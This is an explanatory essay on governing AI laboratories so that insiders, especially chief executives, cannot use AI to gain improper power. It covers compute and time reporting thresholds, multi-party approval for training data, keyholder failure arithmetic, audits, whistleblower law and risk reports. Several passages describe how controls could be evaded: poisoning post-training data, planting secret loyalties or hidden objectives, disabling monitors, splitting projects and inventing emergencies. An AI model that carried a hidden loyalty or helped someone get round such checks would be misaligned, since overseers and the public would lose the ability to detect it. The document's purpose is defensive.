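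AI could help a leader gain power even without new laws. Forethought notes that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use them fully, perhaps mainly against opponents.

Someone has to look at the steps together, because each one alone is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose 1 in 100 chief executives is trying to gain power improperly, and each of the five steps in the table is twice as likely under such a leader as under an honest one. Seeing one step raises the probability of bad intent from 1 percent to only about 2 percent. If the steps are otherwise independent, seeing all five raises it to about 24 percent, which is high enough to justify an investigation but not a dismissal.

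The steps may not be independent. A security scare could lead an honest chief executive to restrict a model, move computing power and promote people he trusts, all in the same month. An investigator who counted each as a separate warning would overestimate the danger.

The comparison with politics has limits. A constitution deliberately divides power, while a company normally expects its chief executive to direct staff and resources. A chief executive also starts without an army or a police force, and would need officials to grant him power over anyone outside the company. But a laboratory can change who gets its chips without telling anyone outside, whereas Hungary's government had to publish its laws, and journalists and opposition parties could object to them.

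### Securities and merger law

Some laws apply once a person or company has accumulated a certain amount of power, even if every step was legal. Under US securities law, an investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose the stake within five business days, along with the source of the money and any plans to change the company. Investors who act together count as one, so three allies with 2 percent each have to report. Investors who do not seek control can usually file a shorter form.

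American merger law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies that enforce it measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Two companies with 20 and 15 percent of a market contribute 400 + 225 = 625 points. If they merge, they contribute 35² = 1,225, an increase of 600. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if the combined company would have more than 30 percent of the market and the merger would add more than 100 points. They may also examine a series of small acquisitions as a whole, and an investigator at a laboratory would need to do something similar.

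Neither body of law punishes growth as such, and monopoly law doesn't either. The US Supreme Court said in 1966 that market power is not illegal when it comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A rule for laboratories would need a similar exception, or it would penalize a company for building the best model.

### A threshold for computing power

A rule could require a laboratory to report when one person comes to direct too much of its computing power. The chief executive formally directs all of it, so the rule would have to count something narrower, such as chips used for projects that only he and his appointees can inspect.

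At a laboratory with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent threshold would be 5,000 chips. If one copy of a model ran on eight chips and handled 50 tasks at once, a private project just under the threshold could work on about 31,000 tasks at the same time. If the laboratory doubled its chips every year, the same 5 percent would allow a project eight times as large after three years. The rule would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a percentage.

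A leader could split one project into four that each use 4 percent, or label the work as safety testing. Adding together projects that serve the same person would help, as it does with allied investors, but someone would have to prove the connection. The leader could also have a partner company run the work on its own chips. Investors have similarly used contracts that track a share's price without transferring the share. In 2008, a federal judge found that the hedge fund TCI had used such contracts to avoid reporting its interest in the railroad company CSX. The appeals court judges could not agree on when the contracts should count as ownership.

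Honest projects would cross the threshold too. A confidential research team might need 10 percent of the chips because its method works. A reporting requirement would burden the team less than a ban, especially if the report went to a regulator and stayed hidden from rivals. A short form could be enough for computing power that serves customers, while an executive's private project would need a full account of its purpose.

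A threshold on computing power would still miss small but important uses. A chief executive who asked one copy of a model for political advice every day would use almost none of the laboratory's chips.

### A threshold for time

Another rule could require a report when a laboratory has used a model internally for more than, for example, three months without releasing it. Release would be hard to define. Anthropic offered the public a version of Mythos, Fable 5, on 9 June, about two months after the April announcement. But Mythos Preview itself was still not in general release in mid-November, more than seven months after the announcement. A laboratory could avoid reporting by releasing a weakened version, so the rule should count the time separately for each dangerous ability instead of each product.

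A fixed period also becomes too long if progress speeds up. In the example from Stix and colleagues, a six-month lead at the normal rate makes a laboratory's algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as those it has released. At the faster rate, the same lead makes them three times as efficient. To keep the gap at 1.7 times, the regulator would have to cut the period to three months.

A laboratory that passes the limit should not have to release the model. That requirement would punish companies for holding back dangerous models, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra. A report to outsiders would tell them about the laboratory's lead without giving them the ability itself.

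Stix and colleagues describe a precedent for controlling a product before its general release. A US company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk. The agency's permit then limits how much of the chemical the company may use and how many people it may expose. Copying the limit on people would be a mistake for AI, because restricting a powerful model to fewer people can give each of them more power. A laboratory would need a minimum number of independent users as well as a maximum.

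Some existing law might cover models that a laboratory has not released. The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use", a phrase that Stix and colleagues think could include internal deployment.

Late reporting could make either threshold ineffective. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk, alleging that he had disclosed his stake in Twitter 11 days late in 2022 and saved at least $150 million by buying more shares at prices that did not yet reflect that stake. Musk denied wrongdoing. The lawsuit came almost three years after the purchases, when he already owned the whole company.

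### Allies and advice

Influence over officials is harder to measure than chips or months. US law does limit some outside advisers. Special government employees, as Musk was in 2025, normally may not serve more than 130 days in a year, and conflict-of-interest law restricts their work on matters that affect their own finances. These rules would cover the advisory post in Kastner's scenario if the chief executive took it as a special government employee, but they would not cover a chief executive who telephones the president as a friend, or officials who put their questions to the company's AI model.

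## Proposals for shared authorization and outside audit

A laboratory can control who changes its models, though not whom its chief executive calls. Most proposals for restraining insiders, including leaders, therefore combine two older practices. They require several people to approve a dangerous action, and they require that someone outside the company be able to check that this happened.

### Changing a model's training data

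Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization for changes to datasets, storage that nobody can overwrite, and a record of every change. They think laboratories probably check the data used in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people, less carefully than text collected from the web, although an insider is much better placed than an outsider to tamper with post-training data. Under their proposal, an engineer who wanted to replace 2,000 post-training examples a week before the company started using the model internally would need approval from at least one other person.

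The engineer files a request that explains the change, includes the old and new data with a digital fingerprint of each, and states where the new examples came from. If an AI model wrote them, the engineer names that model, because a model can pass its preferences to another through data that seems unrelated to those preferences. This works best when both models share a base model.

Five keyholders, who don't include the engineer or her manager, receive the request, and three must approve it. Three of the five might come from the security, safety and data teams, and the other two from outside the company. They read the changed examples, see what the automated filters flagged, and can question the engineer. A keyholder who approves signs the fingerprint of the new data with a personal cryptographic key.

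The signatures cover one exact dataset. If the engineer substitutes different examples after the vote, the fingerprint will no longer match. The training system checks for three valid signatures before it reads the data and will not start without them.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a second round of approvals before the finished model goes into use. Someone independent would confirm that the model on the servers is the one the approvers authorized, and the record would state who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave.

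An administrator who could rewrite the program that checks the signatures could get around all of this. Changes to that program and to the list of keyholders therefore need the same three approvals as the data.

The system records every step, including refusals, in a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the match with the next one. An insider who controlled the log could hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints, so the system sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company every hour, and a rewritten log would not match the outsider's copy.

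An outside reviewer then compares the log with the laboratory's training records and looks for any run that used unapproved data. The reviewer also examines a sample of approved changes. If a laboratory makes 1,000 changes in three months and ten are improper, a random sample of 100 has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is improper, the chance is 10 percent. The reviewer should therefore check every change an executive requested and a sample of the rest.

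The keyholders might still approve poisoned data that looks harmless, but the log would at least record who proposed the change and who signed it.

### Other actions that could need several approvals

The same procedure could cover other actions that give an insider unusual power over a model.

| Action | What the keyholders would approve | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying the weights | A named person, a machine and a time limit | An extra copy made during an approved session |
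| Using a helpful-only model | A stated purpose, with every conversation logged | Private use that fits the stated purpose |
| Disabling a monitor | Which one, for how long, and what replaces it | Misuse that the replacement does not detect |
| Changing the model specification | The exact wording, including any internal version | A vague clause that favors a leader when instructions conflict |
| Deploying a new model | One signed version and its test results | A secret loyalty that the tests did not find |

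Pistillo and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish a list of decisions that only people may authorize. Besides deployments and decisions to weaken oversight of AI agents, the list could include expensive training runs and the choice of which saved model to develop further. Laboratories would also have to disclose any case in which an AI agent made one of these decisions.

As an alternative to shared approval for helpful-only models, Forethought suggests not keeping a general-purpose version. A laboratory could instead make a helpful-only model for a particular safety test and perhaps delete it afterward. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests requiring sufficiently powerful models to follow the specification even inside the company. Safety researchers would lose some convenience, but a chief executive would not have an unrestricted model readily available.

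Shared approval cannot cover everything researchers do. If 200 researchers each adjusted a model once a day, and each change needed three ten-minute approvals, the approvals would take 100 hours a day, or 20 hours for each of the five keyholders. But Forethought warns that any of these adjustments could produce a model that ignores its specification. A practical compromise is to let researchers experiment in an isolated environment, log what they do, and require approvals only when a model leaves that environment.

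### The arithmetic of three approvals out of five

Suppose each keyholder is corruptible with probability 1 in 10, independently of the others. The scheme fails if at least three of the five are corruptible:

P(failure) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

That is about 0.9 percent, less than a tenth of the risk with a single keyholder. But the calculation assumes that nobody can give orders to several keyholders at once.

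A chief executive who appoints three loyal keyholders needs no other approvals. If he also has a 1 in 10 chance of being corrupt, the scheme fails at least 1 time in 10. The next table also includes the cases in which he is honest but three keyholders are corruptible on their own.

| Keyholders the chief executive controls | Chance that the scheme fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 percent |
| One | 1.3 percent |
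| Two | 3.5 percent |
| Three | 10.8 percent |

Adding more keyholders does not solve this, because who appoints them matters more than how many there are. With nine independent keyholders and five required approvals, the risk falls to about 0.09 percent. If the chief executive controls five of the nine, the risk is again at least 10 percent.

The power to dismiss keyholders matters as much as the power to appoint them. A keyholder whom the board appointed may still give in if the chief executive can end her career at the company. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that only the body that appointed a keyholder can remove her.

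### Outside keyholders

A laboratory could require at least one of the three approvals to come from outside. A chief executive who controlled all three inside keyholders would still need one of the two outsiders. With the same 1 in 10 chance for each person, the risk falls from 10.8 percent to about 2.6 percent. Requiring both outsiders to approve would reduce it to about 0.3 percent, but either of them alone could then block the company's work.

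Volunteers from unconnected organizations have held credentials for the internet's root key for years. Their task is much easier, though, because they only have to check that each key ceremony follows its published script. A laboratory's outside keyholder would have to judge whether 2,000 training examples make sense, which takes expertise and access to trade secrets. Few people have that expertise without working for a laboratory or hoping to work for one.

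Whoever appoints the two outside approvers could misuse the system. If a regulator appointed both, the government could delay a company it disliked. A regulator could instead appoint one and an independent board committee the other. If a change required only one outside approval, neither body could then block it alone.

### Emergencies and delay

If each keyholder has a 90 percent chance of answering within an hour, at least three of the five will be available about 99 percent of the time. At night, when each keyholder's chance might be only 50 percent, at least three would be available half the time. A laboratory that needed to repair a model during an attack might not be able to wait.

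A laboratory could lower the requirement to two approvals in an emergency, but if the keyholders are independent, this would raise the chance of failure from 0.9 percent to about 8 percent. It would also give an insider a reason to invent emergencies. Kastner's fictional chief executive gained much of his access by claiming to investigate spies.

The emergency procedure should allow only actions that reduce what a model can do, such as shutting it down or returning to the previous approved version. One person could be allowed to stop a model, while starting or changing one would still require three. Any emergency permission could expire after 24 hours, with an automatic notice to the outside reviewer. The procedure should not let anyone turn off logs, since investigators need them most after an emergency.

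A keyholder could also abuse this asymmetry by repeatedly shutting down a valuable model to help a rival. The laboratory could require a second approval to repeat the same shutdown, and the log would record who ordered each one.

### Limiting what executives can reach

Least privilege is the rule that people get only the access their jobs require. Companies usually apply it to junior staff, but the AI Futures Project would apply it to the chief executive too. A chief executive needs test results, budgets and forecasts, but rarely needs permission to edit training data or disable a monitor, and can request that permission the same way an engineer would.

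Permissions should also expire. Kastner's chief executive collected them over a month, and no one considered them together. If each had lapsed after a week, he would have had to keep renewing them, and a reviewer could have noticed the repeated requests. Requests connected with a confidential investigation could go to a board committee, so that secrecy alone would not exempt them from review.

The AI Futures Project adds that ideally no single person or AI system would understand all of the monitoring. In the story, the chief executive's AI assistant knew the whole development process and could tell him where to interfere. Dividing this knowledge makes the monitoring harder to defeat but also harder to repair.

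Forethought wants security to withstand even the most senior insiders. Its wider recommendations combine rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to spread power among more people. The technical measures include separation of duties, which should continue after AI can do all the research. For example, one team of people might control the specification while another controls the training data, so a chief executive would have to influence several groups to plant a secret loyalty.

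Forethought also proposes a dedicated team that tries, under realistic conditions, to get unauthorized access to helpful-only models and to plant a secret loyalty. The team's tests could include fake requests in the chief executive's name. These could reveal that staff grant such requests without reading them, even at a laboratory with good written rules.

Some of Forethought's proposed rules belong in contracts between laboratories and governments, because neither side can change a contract alone. A contract could forbid a government from using a model for partisan purposes and require the laboratory to audit the model for secret loyalties. If the laboratory's chief executive weakened the audits, the government would have a legal right to object. This protection is weakest when the chief executive and government officials want the same thing.

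### Published specifications and information for outsiders

Forethought recommends that laboratories always show users the specification of the model they are using. For models that do AI research or military work, several independent groups should see the full text, and the public should see a redacted version. The laboratory should also publish how well the model follows the specification, since good rules have little effect if training did not instill them.

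To stop a leader from hiding a change behind an acceptable summary, the laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the full specification along with the summary. Auditors who later read the full text could confirm that it was the version the laboratory had committed to, but they would still have to check that the laboratory used it in training.

Laboratories would share other information, including what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what purposes and with how much computing power. Where this is too sensitive to publish, Forethought proposes that they share it with a significant number of employees, government officials, expert auditors and legislators from all major parties. Including the opposition would make it harder for a president and a friendly chief executive to keep a new ability to themselves.

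Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, and ideally the code and its change history, as well as the finished model. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

### Channels for whistleblowers

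Forethought treats whistleblowing as a safeguard for when other forms of transparency fail, and wants whistleblowers to have secure channels and protection from retaliation. Employees will sometimes be the only people who know that a leader has asked for something improper. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some employees since January 2026. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must also share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses. This exception makes the channel more useful than an ordinary complaints office for reporting a chief executive.

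However, the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on the data team might not qualify. The danger they report must also be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

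A chief executive who personally directs a model to help him gain political power might not fit any of these categories. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report legal violations, but his conduct might be legal. A wider rule could protect anyone who reports that a leader has bypassed the company's own approval process. Employees would then need to show only that the required signatures were missing and would not have to predict a catastrophe.

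### Risk reports on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026, proposes that laboratories regularly explain to regulators why their internal use of AI is acceptably safe. The duty would apply to any internal system riskier than the company's released models, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its goals harder to check.

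Each report would assess whether human insiders, or AI systems misbehaving on their own, have the means to cause serious harm, a motive to do so and an opportunity to escape detection. Evidence that AI systems lack the means will probably weaken as models improve. For example, a report that relied on a model being too weak to plan a cyberattack would need revising once the model could.

If a change seriously undermined the previous report, the company would have to submit a full update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

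Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the start of internal use had triggered a full update, a regulator would have received it by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

The part on human insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing details of access controls could help someone get around them. The annex would give the number of people with each kind of access, including access to helpful-only models, and describe how the company monitors them. It would also give the number of people the company had flagged as possible risks, where employment and privacy law allowed.

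Such reports can reveal weaknesses that a general promise of good security would hide. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more investment in security than it had made so far.

Companies would have to include the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain why they had left out any of the recommended evidence. But the company would still write the report under its chief executive's authority. The proposal counts the people with access but does not count executives separately. A useful addition would be a list of every permission senior leaders hold and every exception they received, signed by someone who answers to the board.

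According to the proposal itself, reports cannot replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators can assess them. An agency with too few experts might not understand how serious an honest warning was.

### What laboratories and governments have adopted

Parts of these proposals are already in force, but none of the measures in the table was designed mainly to control a laboratory's leaders.

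| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach internal use? | Does it reach leaders' conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Voluntary; begun at Anthropic and promised by OpenAI | Yes | Only if the evaluators can see it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Partly, through staff reports |
| California's auditor registry | Adopted | Only if another rule requires an audit | No |
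| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | No specific rule |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits begin in 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audits | Depends on the scope of the audits |
| European Union's AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Arguably | No specific rule |

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to bring outside evaluators into their companies. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has given company laptops, office space and internal tools to six people from METR. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

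METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, a nonprofit that works on biological safety, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish its results.

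Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR's researchers. With access like a risk team's, the researchers should be able to see much of the company's internal use of AI, but not necessarily the chief executive's private sessions with a model. A board that wanted evaluators to check the company's leaders could explicitly include logs of those sessions in the evaluators' access.

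SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, in addition to the summaries they send to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company could therefore comply by writing weak rules for its executives and following them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a laboratory with billions in revenue.

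New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same wording on internal use. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department's experience supervising banks could help, but the office will need AI specialists to judge what laboratories tell it.

Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. If auditors compare a laboratory's conduct with its own plan, they could expose a chief executive who broke the plan but not one who had written himself an exemption. AI can also advance a lot in two years, so the first audits may examine models far more capable than those of 2026. California's registry could help laboratories find auditors, but it does not by itself ensure that any company is inspected.

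The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of these authorities. It can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many developers have signed a code of practice that covers internal use more clearly than the AI Act does. The code includes the developer's own use of a model and requires protection against insider threats. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

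Two bills in Congress would go beyond reporting by granting emergency powers over AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give these powers to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the homeland security secretary. Neither was law when they wrote in November, and either bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Officials could use emergency powers to stop a dangerous laboratory, but they would first need to know what was happening inside it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a federal standard for what companies disclose about their use of AI agents, with independent checks on those disclosures.

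### Whether auditors would stay independent

Critics of outside audit worry that evaluators will become reluctant to criticize the companies they depend on. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, so unlike Enron's auditor, it has no fees to lose. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. An evaluator that published a harsh report might worry about losing both.

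The right to publish without permission reduces this risk, since a company that expelled an evaluator after a critical report would attract attention. A legal right of access would reduce it further. A regulator could also collect a fee from every laboratory, choose the auditors and rotate them, so that no auditor owed its position to the company it inspected. With rotation, however, each new team would need months to learn how the laboratory works.

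A second evaluator would also help, as long as the two did not rely on the same documents chosen by the company.

### Whether audits would leak secrets

An evaluator who can see how a laboratory trains its models could reveal methods that are very valuable to rivals, and so could an outside keyholder. Laboratories also have a safety argument for secrecy, as a dispute over METR's recent work shows.

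METR's November assessment of Anthropic lacks most of the decisive evidence because an earlier arrangement let the company remove any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

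Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was speeding up the company's research would be commercially harmful and could worsen the risks by showing others how to go faster.

His argument supports keeping some findings from the public, but a regulator with secure facilities could still see the full evidence. Evaluators could also work only on the company's premises and computers. Forethought also mentions letting auditors question an AI system that can read sensitive data but cannot pass on the confidential parts. That would protect secrets well, but a chief executive who controlled the system could also control its answers.

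Most information about a leader's conduct has little commercial value. A record that he disabled a monitor would not help a rival train a better model. Laboratories can therefore protect their methods without hiding who approved an exception.

### Whether approvals would become a formality

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Busy keyholders may approve every request without reading it, and auditors may check only that each form has three signatures. A chief executive could then cite a perfect record as evidence that his project was safe.

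Pistillo and colleagues would extend their planted-fault tests to the people who authorize major decisions. Suppose each of the five keyholders misses a planted flaw one time in five. If they judge independently, at least three will approve it about 6 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading AI summary, they may miss it together, which could raise the figure to 20 percent. Keyholders should therefore see the original data as well as the summary, and at least one should examine it without knowing how the others voted.

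A laboratory that ran these tests itself could make them too easy. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from US intelligence agencies to attack laboratories' systems, and private security companies to try to poison their models. An outside reviewer could also test the approval process by sending a request that breaks a rule and appears to come from the chief executive. If three keyholders sign it, the laboratory needs different keyholders, or someone else to appoint them.
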